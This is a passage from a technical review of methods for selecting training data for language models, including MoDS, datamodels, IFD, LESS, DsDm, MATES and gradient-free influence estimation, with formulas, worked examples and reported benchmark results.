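In the paper's examples, a good definition of economics scored 6.44, a response that claimed to have assigned a task to a design team scored −0.006, and the answer "11" to 2³ + 3² (which is 17) scored −3.09. Du and colleagues set α to 0 for the Alpaca dataset, so only the definition passes the first step. Since β was also 0, the instruction would pass the second test if the tuned model's own definition scored −1, but would be unnecessary if it scored 5.

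Together, the two tests find instructions for which the dataset's answer is better than the model's. For a larger mixture of datasets, Du and colleagues set α to 1 and β to −1, so for every instruction that passed both tests, the dataset's response scored at least two points higher than the model's. This gap shows how much the model's answer could improve, which is different from the effect of training on the example. The model may lack the knowledge to learn the better answer from one example, or a few examples of a common skill may fix thousands of poor answers.

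AI judges rated Llama 2 7B higher when it was trained on 1,000 examples that MoDS chose from Alpaca than when it was trained on all 52,000. The 4,000 examples that MoDS chose from the mixture also gave a better model than the full 214,526. They did much better than 4,000 chosen from the same mixture for quality and variety alone, so the necessity score, which measures the model's weaknesses, seems to be useful. Adding more than 3,000 necessary instructions brought no clear gain.

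Poorly answered instructions helped here, while Kung and colleagues found difficult tasks useless. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because Kung and colleagues' difficult tasks were ones where the model gave its answers a low probability, and such answers can still be good. Du and colleagues had also removed badly answered examples from the dataset before looking for the model's failures. Without that step, selecting by necessity score would favour instructions that nobody could answer well, including ones that make no sense.

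The method also depends on the reward model's biases. If the reward model gives low scores to all short answers to arithmetic problems, even correct ones, those examples fail the quality test and never reach the necessity test, however much the model being trained would benefit from them.

### The averaged datamodel score

A datamodel gives each training example a weight for a single target example. To score data for a whole target set, a developer fits one datamodel per target example and averages the weights:

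$$s_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_{ij}$$

Here β*ᵢⱼ* is the weight of training example *i* in the datamodel for target example *j*, and *m* is the size of the target set. Because the datamodels predict loss, the developer keeps the examples with the smallest scores, and a negative score means that an example helps. (Leave-one-out effects have the opposite sign, because they describe removing an example.)

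For instance, a developer might have four candidates and two target questions:

| Candidate | Weight for question 1 | Weight for question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| X | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Y | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Z | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

If there is room for two examples, the developer picks X and W, which together are predicted to lower average loss by 0.22. W is worth choosing only because it helps so much with question 1. If the target set contained only question 2, W would be the worst of the four, and the developer would pick X and Y. Like other additive scores, the average can overvalue examples that overlap.

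The three scores need different things because they answer different questions:

| Score | What it needs | What question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt uncertainty | The model under development | Does the model's confidence in its answer depend on the wording of the instruction? |
| Reward-based necessity | The model under development and a reward model | Does the model already answer this instruction well? |
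| Averaged datamodel score | A target set, and either many trained models or gradients from a few | How would including this example change the average loss on the target set? |

A developer without a clear goal can still use prompt uncertainty or necessity, but cannot compute a datamodel score at all.

### Whether datamodel scores track performance best

Qin and colleagues say that datamodel scores correlate better with downstream performance than uncertainty or reward scores do, because the evaluation set provides feedback on the selection, but they report no correlations to support this. They collect published results for importance-based methods, but none of those methods uses prompt uncertainty or reward-based necessity, so the results can't show which of the three kinds of score is best.

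The datamodel methods DsDm and MATES both beat random selection in most comparisons. DsDm, which computes its datamodel weights with TRAK, did better on seven of ten tasks, with an average gain of 1.3 percentage points. MATES, which trains a small model to predict each example's influence as training goes on, did better in 17 of 18 comparisons, with an average gain of 1.2 points.

DSIR, which weights documents by how much their words resemble a target set, beat random selection on all eight of its tasks, by an average of 2.1 points. The experiments used different models, pools and tests, so this result doesn't show that DSIR is the better method. But DSIR appears to benefit from a target set even though it makes no predictions about any model. The reason Qin and colleagues give for their remark therefore supports selecting data with a goal in mind, but offers little support for datamodels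 in particular.

The remark is, in a narrow sense, true almost by definition, because a score fitted to predict the loss on a target set should correlate with that loss better than a score computed without seeing the set. But developers usually care about accuracy, and Qin and colleagues warn in the same survey that loss may not track it. They add that researchers have to model the relationship separately for each task and model. This warning applies to datamodel scores as much as to any other loss-based score.

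The evidence on uncertainty is mixed. Qin and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which selecting data by ordinary uncertainty measures, such as the entropy of the model's predictions, did worse than random selection on three instruction datasets. But prompt uncertainty beat random selection in Kung and colleagues' experiments, so the result for one kind of uncertainty may not apply to another. Testing the remark properly would require scoring the same pool by uncertainty, reward and datamodel scores, tuning the same model on each selection, and measuring accuracy, including on tasks unlike those in the target set.

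### Methods that fit more than one category

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and that the boundaries are hard to draw. They classify a method by what its developers emphasised and by which objective in the survey comes closest. The reward model is an easy case, since it can measure either quality or importance depending on whose answer it scores. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is harder. It compares a model's average loss per token on a response with and without the instruction:

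$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{loss on the response, given the instruction}}{\text{loss on the response alone}}$$

A response with a loss of 2.0 alone and 0.5 with the instruction has an IFD of 0.25, which means the instruction made the response much easier to predict. If the instruction lowers the loss only to 1.8, the IFD is 0.9. If it raises the loss to 2.2, the IFD is 1.1, which suggests that the instruction and response don't match. Developers discard examples with scores above 1 and prefer high scores among the rest.

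Qin and colleagues classify IFD under quality. That fits the cut-off at 1, which removes mismatched pairs, but the method also favours high scores, which indicate instructions that are hard for the model to follow. The survey's own definition puts instruction difficulty and model ability under importance. The original method also trains the model briefly on a small sample before scoring, so that the scores suit that model.

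There is still a case for calling IFD a quality score. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* that GPT-2, an old model, gives IFD rankings that correlate highly with those of much larger Llama 2 models. If the ranking barely depends on the model, it may be mostly a property of the text.

A high IFD may not mean that an instruction is difficult. Du and colleagues object that the score uses a single response per instruction, when many different responses could be good. For example, "Write a poem about autumn" barely helps a model predict the words of any particular poem, so the instruction paired with one such poem could have an IFD near 1 even if the model writes good autumn poems.

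DEITA multiplies a complexity score by a quality score and skips near-copies. Qin and colleagues classify it in two different ways in their survey. Their table of methods marks it for quality and diversity but not importance. Later they write that it gives equal emphasis to quality and importance, evidently counting complexity as importance.

The surveys group DSIR with datamodels. Both need a target set, but a document's DSIR score doesn't depend on which model the developer plans to train, or on whether anyone trains one. The shared word "importance" may be part of the reason for the grouping. DSIR computes importance weights in the statistical sense, which are ratios of two probabilities and don't measure whether a model needs an example.

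The classification of attribution methods is the most confusing. Qin and colleagues put datamodels among the model-based indicators, which are supposed to exclude gradient-based methods. But DsDm, their main example of a datamodel method, uses TRAK's gradient-based weights. They put influence functions in a separate gradient-based group with LESS, which compares the gradients of candidate and target examples. Leave-one-out effects and a relative of the Shapley value appear in another group, for methods based on losses and errors.

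The survey therefore spreads estimates of the effect of training on an example over three parts, each of which also contains scores that don't estimate this effect. For example, the group based on losses and errors includes a count of how often a model gets an example wrong after getting it right. This count may be a good sign of difficulty, but it doesn't show whether learning the example improves the model on anything else.

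### Uncertainty as a reason to reject data

Kung and colleagues look for data that a model is uncertain about, whereas the method of Yuan and colleagues, GradFiltering, avoids it. GradFiltering trains five small sets of added parameters, known as LoRA adapters, on top of a frozen copy of GPT-2. The adapters start from different random values, so they learn somewhat differently. After one epoch and again after two, the method records the length of each example's gradient for each adapter. The score, a gradient signal-to-noise ratio, is

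$$u = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_1} \times \frac{1}{V_2}$$

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the average gradient lengths after the first and second epochs, and *V*₂ is the variance across adapters after the second. (The full formula adds a small constant to both denominators to avoid dividing by zero.) A high score means that the example's gradient shrank a lot and that the adapters ended up agreeing about its size.

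If an example's average gradient length falls from 4 to 2, the relative drop is 0.5. The example scores 1 if the variance is 0.5, and 0.25 if the variance is 2. An example whose gradient length falls only from 4 to 3.6 can also score 1 if the variance is 0.1.

Prompt uncertainty and GradFiltering measure different kinds of disagreement, so they conflict less than they appear to. Prompt uncertainty compares a model's responses to different wordings before it has learned a task, while GradFiltering compares several adapters after they have trained on the example. An instruction could do well on both scores if the model's responses to it vary at first but every adapter then learns it in the same way. A mislabelled example might also produce varied responses at first, but if the adapters still disagree after training, only GradFiltering would reject it.

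GradFiltering uses gradients, but it is not an attribution method. It has no target set, and an example's gradient may shrink because the adapters trained on that example or because they trained on others like it. The score measures how well the proxy learned the example, but not whether learning it helped with anything else. It also ignores the gradient's direction. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since an example with an ordinary gradient length may still push the model towards a rare skill.

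The formula may also be biased towards examples with small gradients. Halving every gradient length leaves the relative drop the same but divides the variance by four, so the score becomes four times as high. Examples with small gradients may simply be the ones that GPT-2 finds easy. Yuan and colleagues consider the worry that their method favours easy data, and reply that judges preferred the models trained on it.

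The GradFiltering experiments covered selections of 5%, 10% and 15% from two datasets of 52,000 examples, with two sizes of Llama 2 and two ways of tuning them. In 19 of these 24 settings, with two language models as judges, GradFiltering matched or beat both random selection and Superfiltering, which ranks examples by GPT-2's IFD scores. A smaller test with human judges compared models tuned on a selected 10% of the data with models tuned on all of it. The 10% models won 44 comparisons and lost 37 on one dataset, and won 49 and lost 43 on the other. Margins that small could easily be chance, but they suggest that a tenth of the data was about as good as all of it. They don't show that the scoring helped, because the human judges saw no models trained on a random tenth.

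### Five ways to sort the same methods

Other surveys classify methods differently. Albalak and colleagues split every method into a utility function and a selection mechanism, and also classify methods by their effect on the pool. Distribution matching picks data that resemble a target distribution, which may be as precise as "French" or as vague as "high quality". Diversification removes similar items so that the remaining data cover the full range. They also distinguish filtering, which keeps or drops each document, from mixing, which can repeat documents.

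*A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by what scores the data: a system of indicators with fixed formulas, a trainable language model such as Llama, a powerful outside model such as ChatGPT, or a small model. *Take the Essence and Discard the Dross* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by where their information about quality comes from. That information may come from the dataset itself, from an outside model's preferences, or from an example's influence on a model's output, and the survey counts the last two as external. Deng and colleagues cover attribution and group methods by how they measure influence. Their main groups are influence functions, weighted averages of an example's contributions (such as Shapley values), methods that follow the training run, and simulators such as datamodels.

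The table classifies six methods under each scheme. Entries in italics are inferred from the scheme's definitions, and the others are the surveys' own placements.

| Method | Qin and colleagues | Albalak and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | Quality | *Neither matching nor diversifying* | Trainable model | Internal | *Not attribution* |
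| Prompt uncertainty | Importance (uncertainty) | *Neither matching nor diversifying* | Trainable model | *Internal* | *Not attribution* |
| MoDS | Quality, with its second step under importance | *Diversifying, in part* | Small model | External (influence) | *Not attribution* |
| DSIR | Importance (beside datamodels) | *Matching* | *Indicators* | *External, in neither subgroup* | *Not attribution* |
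| DsDm | Importance (datamodel) | *Neither, though it has a target* | *Small model* | *External (influence)* | *Influence function* |
| LESS | Importance (gradients) | *Matching, by gradient* | *Trainable model* | External (influence) | *Training dynamics* |

Qin and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for noticing what a selection lacks. They observe that methods combining several criteria often leave out importance, so a developer who filters for good answers and removes copies might also check what the model already knows. MoDS covers all three criteria, under the names quality, coverage and necessity. They also point out that the order in which criteria are applied matters. A method that filters for quality first can never recover an example that failed, even if it was the only one of its kind, whereas a weighted combination of scores could keep it. The scheme is less helpful for understanding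 what a score means, because "importance" covers everything from word length to influence functions.

Albalak and colleagues' scheme usefully separates the score from the decision about what to keep. In MoDS, for instance, the reward model works the same way in both steps, and the developer changes only which text it scores and whether to keep examples above or below the threshold. Their distinction between matching and diversifying works well for pretraining data, their main subject. It fits poorly with scores that describe a model's weaknesses, because an instruction that a model answers badly may neither resemble a target nor add variety.

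Wang and colleagues sort methods by scorer, which roughly indicates how much a method costs and how far it depends on outside companies. They warn that paying for a model like GPT-4 to score hundreds of thousands of instructions is expensive. But the categories can be misleading. They class MoDS as a small-model method because its reward model is small, yet the large model must be tuned an extra time and then answer every instruction that passed the quality test, which probably takes far more compute than running the reward model. The same formula can also change category, since IFD scores count as a trainable-model method when Llama computes them but would count as a small-model method if GPT-2 did.

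Wang and colleagues also point out that the field has no uniform way to evaluate selection methods, which makes it hard to tell which method is better. They collect a few results that share a dataset, a model and a measure, but most pairs of methods have no such comparison. On a scale where 1 means equal to a Llama 2 7B model tuned on all of Alpaca, IFD scored 1.43 with 5% of the data (about 2,600 examples) and MoDS scored 1.48 with 2,000 examples.

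Liu and colleagues estimated how a dozen methods would compare on Alpaca with Llama 2, taking account of how much data each one keeps. They ranked IFD as the most efficient and AlpaGasus, which uses ChatGPT to rate each example, as the least. They also found that methods tailored to a model tend to work better but are harder to reuse. When they switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3, IFD's performance ratio fell from 1.75 to 1.51, while that of AlpaGasus stayed at about 1.28.

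The full ranking is less reliable. Several methods had no results in the required form, so Liu and colleagues inferred them from other benchmarks. For example, they rank LESS above Superfiltering because LESS has an inferred ratio of 1.49 and Superfiltering a reported ratio of 1.48. They excluded MoDS, which had a ratio of 3.34 with only 2% of the data, because they considered its two phases equivalent to selecting twice.

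Their classification has a problem with the word "influence". Under an example's influence on a model's output, they group four quite different methods:

- MoDS checks how well the model answers an instruction before training on it.
- Nuggets, another selection method, places an example in the prompt and measures whether the model does better on a set of other tasks, without changing any parameters.
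- SHED estimates Shapley values for clusters of examples.
- LESS compares gradients.

SHED and LESS estimate an effect of training. Nuggets measures the effect of including an example in the prompt, which may not predict the effect of training on it, and MoDS doesn't measure any effect of the example. Liu and colleagues classify IFD as internal information but later list it among the methods based on influence.

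Deng and colleagues' scheme avoids this confusion because every method in it must be defined by a model behaviour, a part of the training data and a way of measuring how the data affects the behaviour. It is therefore the best of the five for identifying which counterfactual a score estimates. Its boundaries are still imperfect, since it classes a datamodel fitted by retraining as a simulator but puts DsDm under influence functions because DsDm uses TRAK. The same requirement also excludes most of the methods developers use to select data, including four of the six in the table.

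## Turning attribution scores into a data selector

In 2024, three research groups turned attribution methods into data selectors. DsDm and MATES choose pretraining text, and LESS chooses examples for instruction tuning. Attribution explains a single output, but each group had to score documents for their effect on a target set. They also had to score documents that the scoring model might never have trained on.

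DsDm and LESS are offline methods that score the pool once, before the main training run, while MATES works online and rescores the pool as the model learns. All three assume that the effect of a set of examples is the sum of their individual effects.

### DsDm: datamodels for a whole target set

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, selected from C4, which they cut into 217 million examples of 1,024 tokens each. The method has four steps:

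1. Train four proxy models with 125 million parameters, each on a random 38% of the pool.
2. With each proxy, compute a compressed gradient for every example in the pool.
3. Use TRAK to turn these gradients into a datamodel for each example in the target set.
4. Average the datamodel weights over the target set and keep the examples with the lowest averages.

Each proxy trained on only 38% of the pool but scored all of it. This is possible because TRAK needs only a candidate's gradient, and a model can supply a gradient for any text. Engstrom and colleagues also had to change what TRAK predicts. It was built for classifiers, which make one prediction per example, whereas a language model makes one per token. They therefore added up the log-odds of the correct tokens:

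$$f(x;\theta) = \sum_{j=2}^{T} \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

where *pⱼ* is the probability the model gives to token *j* when it is correct, and *T* is the number of tokens.

The DsDm paper first selected data for one task at a time and tested small models on held-out questions from the same task. DsDm was best or tied for best on all four tasks, and its models matched one trained on random text with ten times the compute. DSIR and a text classifier, which select text that resembles the questions, did no better than random selection on two of the tasks.

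The text DsDm chose often looked useless. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the selection included an advert for leather sofas and a dictionary entry that trailed off into repetitive nonsense. As a check, the researchers trained a model on the lowest-ranked examples, many of which contained questions and answers. It did much worse than a model trained on random text.

DsDm was then used to select data for general ability, with a target set that mixed SQuAD, trivia questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, and LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage). A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected data averaged 38.3% on 15 other benchmarks, against 36.3% for the same model trained on random text. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random text with twice the compute also averaged 38.3%. The classifier, DSIR and SemDeDup (a form of semantic deduplication)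 did not clearly beat random selection. Giving the classifier and DSIR the same three target tasks as DsDm did not help.

The average conceals a large difference between kinds of test. Each figure below is the mean accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Kind of test | 1.3B, random text | 1.3B, DsDm | 1.8B, random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
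| Common sense | 54.8 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The whole net gain came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, which SQuAD and Jeopardy were meant to represent. Accuracy fell slightly on tests of language understanding, which LAMBADA was meant to represent. So the target set steered the model towards some, but not all, of the skills the researchers wanted.

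Scoring took about 1.2 billion forward and backward passes through the proxies. By the 6*ND* rule, this is roughly 9 × 10²⁰ operations, more than four times the compute used to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Engstrom and colleagues reply that developers usually train much larger models and can reuse the stored gradients. The first argument works only if scores from a small proxy remain valid for a large model.

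### LESS: comparing gradients with a few examples

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, wanted to teach a model a particular skill using only a handful of examples of it. Their pool held about 270,000 instruction examples from four public collections. Their target sets had 285 questions for MMLU, 69 for BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and just nine for TyDiQA, which asks questions about passages in nine languages. The method adapts TracIn:

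1. Tune a pretrained model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, using LoRA, and save a checkpoint after each.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's gradient, rescale it as the Adam optimizer would, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. At each checkpoint, average the gradients of the target examples for each subtask, such as one language or one school subject.
4. Score each candidate by how closely its rescaled gradient lines up with each subtask's average, and keep its highest score.
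5. Tune the model on the top 5% of candidates.

As a formula, the score is

$$s(z) = \max_j \sum_{i} \eta_i \cos\big(\bar g_{j,i},\, \Gamma_i(z)\big)$$

where *ḡ* is the average gradient of subtask *j* at checkpoint *i*, Γ is the candidate's rescaled gradient and η is the learning rate. Because the score is a maximum, a candidate that is very useful for Bengali questions can rank highly even if it does nothing for the other languages. DsDm's average would mark it down.

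The short training run in step 1 supplies the checkpoints that TracIn needs, which can't come from the main run because it starts only after the data is chosen. When Xia and colleagues skipped this step and took gradients from the pretrained model, the average score over the three tests was 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for the full method. Allowing for Adam seems to matter less. It raised the average from 49.7 to 50.5 in a version with a longer first step.

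The other change was to use the cosine, which is the dot product of two gradients divided by both their lengths. A response's gradient is an average over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, and the raw dot product ranks them lower as a result. Dividing by length corrects for this, but it also discards part of TracIn's raw product, which is supposed to estimate how much a training step lowers the target loss. Suppose the target gradient has length 1, a one-word answer has a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.3 with the target, and a worked solution has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The raw products are 1.5 and 0.9, so the one-word answer ranks higher by raw product and the worked solution ranks higher by cosine.

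This happened in practice for BBH, where responses chosen by raw product averaged 19 tokens, against 105 for random ones, and the model trained on them was worse than one trained on random responses. Responses chosen by cosine averaged 101 tokens. Xia and colleagues suggest that some tokens in a long response help and others don't, and that the right remedy would be to select individual tokens, which took too much compute. They don't think the result refutes the original formula.

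The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. All the selection methods kept 5% of the pool:

| Tuning data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 46.4 | 38.3 |
| Random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| DSIR | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS with raw products | 47.3 | 52.3 | 37.4 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
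| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

DSIR has to estimate word frequencies from the target set, and nine examples are far too few for that, so its scores here don't show how well it would do with a larger set. The selected examples suggest why LESS did better than matching text. For a Bengali question about a passage, BM25 and the internal-state method picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS picked an English question about a passage.

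Xia and colleagues also tuned Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Across the three models and three tests, tuning on the data LESS selected always beat tuning on a random selection, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat tuning on the whole pool in five of the nine cases. But on MMLU, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B scored slightly higher with no tuning than with LESS (55.3 against 54.0 for Llama, and 62.4 against 61.8 for Mistral). A selector can only choose from what the pool contains, and this pool may have contained little that could further improve their answers to exam questions.

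Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 processor. After that, selecting data for a new target took under a minute.

### MATES: predicting influence as the model learns

LESS would take far too much compute for pretraining. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, avoided computing gradients for most of the pool by training a small model to predict influence from the text. The procedure repeats every 10,000 training steps:

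1. Train the main model on random data for the first 10,000 steps.
2. Take a sample of documents. For each one, start from the current checkpoint, take a single training step on that document, and record how much the loss on the target set falls.
3. Tune BERT-base, a small text model, to predict these recorded falls.
4. Use BERT to score the whole pool, and select a fifth of it, favouring high scores.
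5. Train the main model on the selection for 10,000 steps, then return to step 2 with the new checkpoint.

The score in step 2 is a direct measurement:

$$I(x) = L(\text{target};\theta) - L(\text{target};\theta_x)$$

where θ*ₓ* is the model after one step on document *x*. It involves no Hessian and no assumption that training has finished. The counterfactual is narrow, though, since it covers only the immediate effect of one step. A document that prepares the model to learn something later would score poorly.

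Step 4 uses a method called Gumbel top-*k*, which makes the selection partly random. It divides each score by a temperature τ, adds random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and keeps the *k* highest totals:

$$\frac{s_i}{\tau} + G_i, \qquad G_i = -\log(-\log U_i)$$

where each *Uᵢ* is a random number between 0 and 1. The result is the same as drawing documents one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(*sᵢ*/τ). If three documents score 2, 1 and 0 and τ is 1, their chances of being drawn first are 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.2 the first has a 99% chance, and at a very high temperature the choice is almost random.

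The noise keeps the selection from consisting entirely of the highest-scoring kind of text. But it is a crude way to get variety, because it doesn't depend on how similar the documents are. Two copies of the same page are as likely to appear together as two equally good pages on different subjects.

Yu and colleagues trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens from C4. LAMBADA was the target set, and they measured average accuracy on nine other tasks. Compute, in units of 10¹⁹ operations, includes both selection and training:

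| Method | Accuracy, 410M | Compute | Accuracy, 1B | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 6.35 | 46.4 | 17.67 |
| DSIR | 44.3 | 6.35 | 46.3 | 17.67 |
| LESS | 44.6 | 246.35 | not run | not run |
| DsDm | 44.9 | 10.72 | 46.7 | 22.04 |
| QuRating | 45.2 | 26.35 | 46.9 | 37.67 |
| SemDeDup | 45.2 | 7.81 | 47.1 | 19.13 |
| MATES | 45.8 | 8.11 | 47.5 | 19.97 |

Selection took 21.7% of the total compute for the smaller model and 11.5% for the larger one. The share falls because scoring the pool with BERT takes the same compute whatever the size of the main model. At 1 billion parameters, MATES matched the accuracy of random selection with 43.3% of the total compute.

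MATES's gains over random selection are about twice those of QuRating, which Yu and colleagues treat as the leading competing method. SemDeDup is harder to beat. At 1 billion parameters it came within 0.4 points of MATES, even though it uses no target set and doesn't estimate influence. The standard errors for the individual tasks imply a sampling error of about 0.4 points in each average, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

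The case for rescoring is stronger. Yu and colleagues also tested a fixed scorer, a BERT model trained once on influence measured at a single checkpoint of a model trained on random data. The correlation between its predictions and the influence measured at other points in training never exceeded 0.5. With regular updates, the correlation reached about 0.7 by step 40,000. Data chosen by the fixed scorer also led to lower accuracy, especially early in training.

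Individual documents moved a long way in the ranking of 80,000. A Wikipedia passage about American football ranked near the very top at step 20,000 and 22,998th at step 30,000. A page about forklift training ranked 5,954th at step 10,000 and near the top at step 40,000. Some of this movement is probably noise, since a document that tops such a long list is likely to be there partly by chance. But noise alone would not explain why updating the scorer improved the model.

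### How far scores carry over between models

DsDm uses scores from a 125-million-parameter model to choose data for a model ten times larger. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this kind of shortcut in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models of different sizes on ten training sets, including academic papers, Wikipedia and selections made by DsDm and DSIR. They then checked whether the small models' losses could predict those of a 760-million-parameter model trained on the same data.

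Proxies with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less compute to train, gave good results. They explained 0.99 of the variation (*R*²) on C4 and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and 0.97 on LAMBADA and the trivia test TriviaQA, but only 0.65 on SQuAD. Proxies with 40 million parameters, which took 370 times less compute, predicted poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA. A proxy could be useful even when its accuracy was no better than chance, because its loss still correlated with the larger model's.

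These correlations come from comparing whole training sets that differ enormously. Predicting that Wikipedia is better than software documentation for answering trivia is much easier than ranking two similar web pages. Khaddaj and colleagues tested scores for individual examples only in image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large image collection, the linear datamodeling score fell from 0.21 to 0.19 when the attribution scores came from a model 1,000 times smaller. This drop was small, but even the full-sized model's scores predicted the results of retraining poorly.

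They also used proxies of different sizes to select text with DsDm. Proxies orders of magnitude smaller than the full-sized model could work as well as it did, and only the smallest were clearly worse. The gaps they tested between proxy and full-sized model are modest compared with those developers use. For example, each of Olmo 3's mixture proxies used about two million times less compute than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

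Model size may matter less than how closely the two models are related. Xia and colleagues explain that scores should transfer when pairs of examples have similar gradient products in both models. When they used Llama 2 7B to choose data for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, its scores gave better results than each model's own scores in three of six cases and equal results in a fourth. On TyDiQA, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 32.6 with data chosen using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia, compared with 14.9 with random data, though they ran this test only once. But when they used Pythia models to choose data for Llama 2 7B, the results were no better than with random selection, and they were worse with the smallest Pythia.

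### Building a proxy from the target model

A developer who wants a related proxy is limited to the sizes the model's makers have released. Chen, Qi and colleagues instead make a proxy by compressing the model they plan to tune (*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2026). Their method, IProX, replaces each large weight matrix *W* with the product of two thin ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two matrices of rank 512 have a quarter as many weights as *W*.

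The usual way to do this keeps the compressed weights as close as possible to the originals. In a small test network, that preserved the loss fairly well but quickly scrambled the ranking of examples by influence. Chen and colleagues instead minimise a weighted error:

$$\big\lVert C_\delta^{1/2}\,(W-\hat W)\,C_h^{1/2} \big\rVert^2$$

Here *Ŵ* is the compressed matrix, *C_h* describes the layer's typical inputs and *C_δ* describes the typical error signals at its output. Compression errors therefore count most in the directions that affect gradients most. (K-FAC also uses *C_h* and *C_δ* to approximate the Hessian.) In a second stage, further training brings the proxy's gradients closer to the original model's and keeps its output probabilities similar.

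For Qwen3-4B, a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy made this way chose better data than the ready-made Qwen3-1.7B. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the method used less than half the compute of scoring with the full model. A tiny proxy saves much more compute, so IProX suits developers who would otherwise compute gradients with the full model.

### Scoring without gradients

Computing gradients takes a lot of memory as well as time, because the backward pass needs the stored results of the forward pass. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOIF*, cite a measurement of more than 12 times the memory of a forward pass for one 13-billion-parameter model. A developer with modest hardware may be able to run such a model but not to compute influence scores with it. ZOIF estimates influence using only forward passes:

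1. Shift the parameters slightly in several random directions and record how the target loss changes. Together these changes give an estimate of the target gradient.
2. Solve an optimisation problem, again using only forward passes, whose answer *v* approximates the inverse Hessian multiplied by that gradient.
3. For each candidate *z*, measure how its loss changes when the parameters move a small distance δ along *v*:

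$$s(z) \approx \frac{L(z;\theta+\delta v) - L(z;\theta)}{\delta}$$

Moving along *v* raises the target loss. If it also raises the loss on *z*, training on *z* should move the model in the opposite direction and lower the target loss. Each candidate needs only two forward passes, because *v* is the same for all of them.

In He and colleagues' experiments, ZOIF selected data about as well as the methods they compared it with, and sometimes better, while using far less memory and about the same total time. Its main weakness is noise in *v*, because a few random directions cover very little of a space with billions of dimensions. He and colleagues also took scores from the pretrained model without a short tuning run first, a shortcut that made LESS almost useless. The two methods differ in other ways, including ZOIF's use of the Hessian, so it isn't clear why the shortcut hurt LESS but apparently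 not ZOIF.

### Refreshing only some of the gradients

Methods that rescore data during training have to recompute every candidate's gradient at each checkpoint. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (Su, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured how quickly old gradients go out of date by combining candidate gradients from one checkpoint with target gradients from a checkpoint 40 steps later. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with a fully updated one. But its top tenth missed 10% to 22% of the examples a full update would have chosen, because small errors matter most near the cut-off.

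The CDIS method therefore recomputes gradients only for candidates that might be chosen. It ranks the pool using old gradients, recomputes gradients for the top 30%, and adjusts the remaining scores to the same scale. In all seven settings tested, this selected exactly the same top tenth as recomputing every gradient, and the gradient stage ran about 3.5 times faster. Over four checkpoints, it needs 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 gradients per example instead of 4. If the old and new scores for the recomputed examples disagree, the developer knows that the old gradients are no longer safe to use.

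However, an accurate update did not make the selection good. Su and colleagues built a pool of 5,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 5,000 general instructions from the Dolly collection, with GSM8K as the target. The 1,000 examples with the highest influence were all mathematics problems, but the model tuned on them scored 13 points lower on mathematics than one tuned on a random sample.

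They fixed this with quotas. Half the selection had to come from each source, and each half had to be spread evenly over four ranges of prompt length. CDIS then scored about 12 points above random selection. A random sample of this pool would meet those quotas almost exactly, so the improvement must come mainly from choosing high scorers within each group. The influence scores were evidently useful within a group but misleading for comparing mathematics problems with general instructions. Recomputing every gradient and applying the same quotas scored another 4.3 points higher, but scores usually vary by about that much between training runs.

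### Subtracting the overlap between examples

Quotas require someone to decide which groups matter. The interaction-aware method of Heo and colleagues estimates the overlap from the model itself. It does this by including the curvature of the target loss, which ordinary influence leaves out. If *S* is the set chosen so far, the predicted change in loss from adding *z* is

$$m(z \mid S) = -\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}u_z + \frac{1}{N^2}\,u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_z + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_z^{\top} H_f\, u_z$$

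Here *N* is the size of the original training set, *H_f* is the Hessian of the target loss, *u_z* is the inverse training Hessian times the gradient of *z*, and *u_S* is the sum of these vectors over *S*. The first term is ordinary influence. The middle term penalizes *z* more when it would move the model the same way as the examples already chosen, and the last term penalizes a large step.

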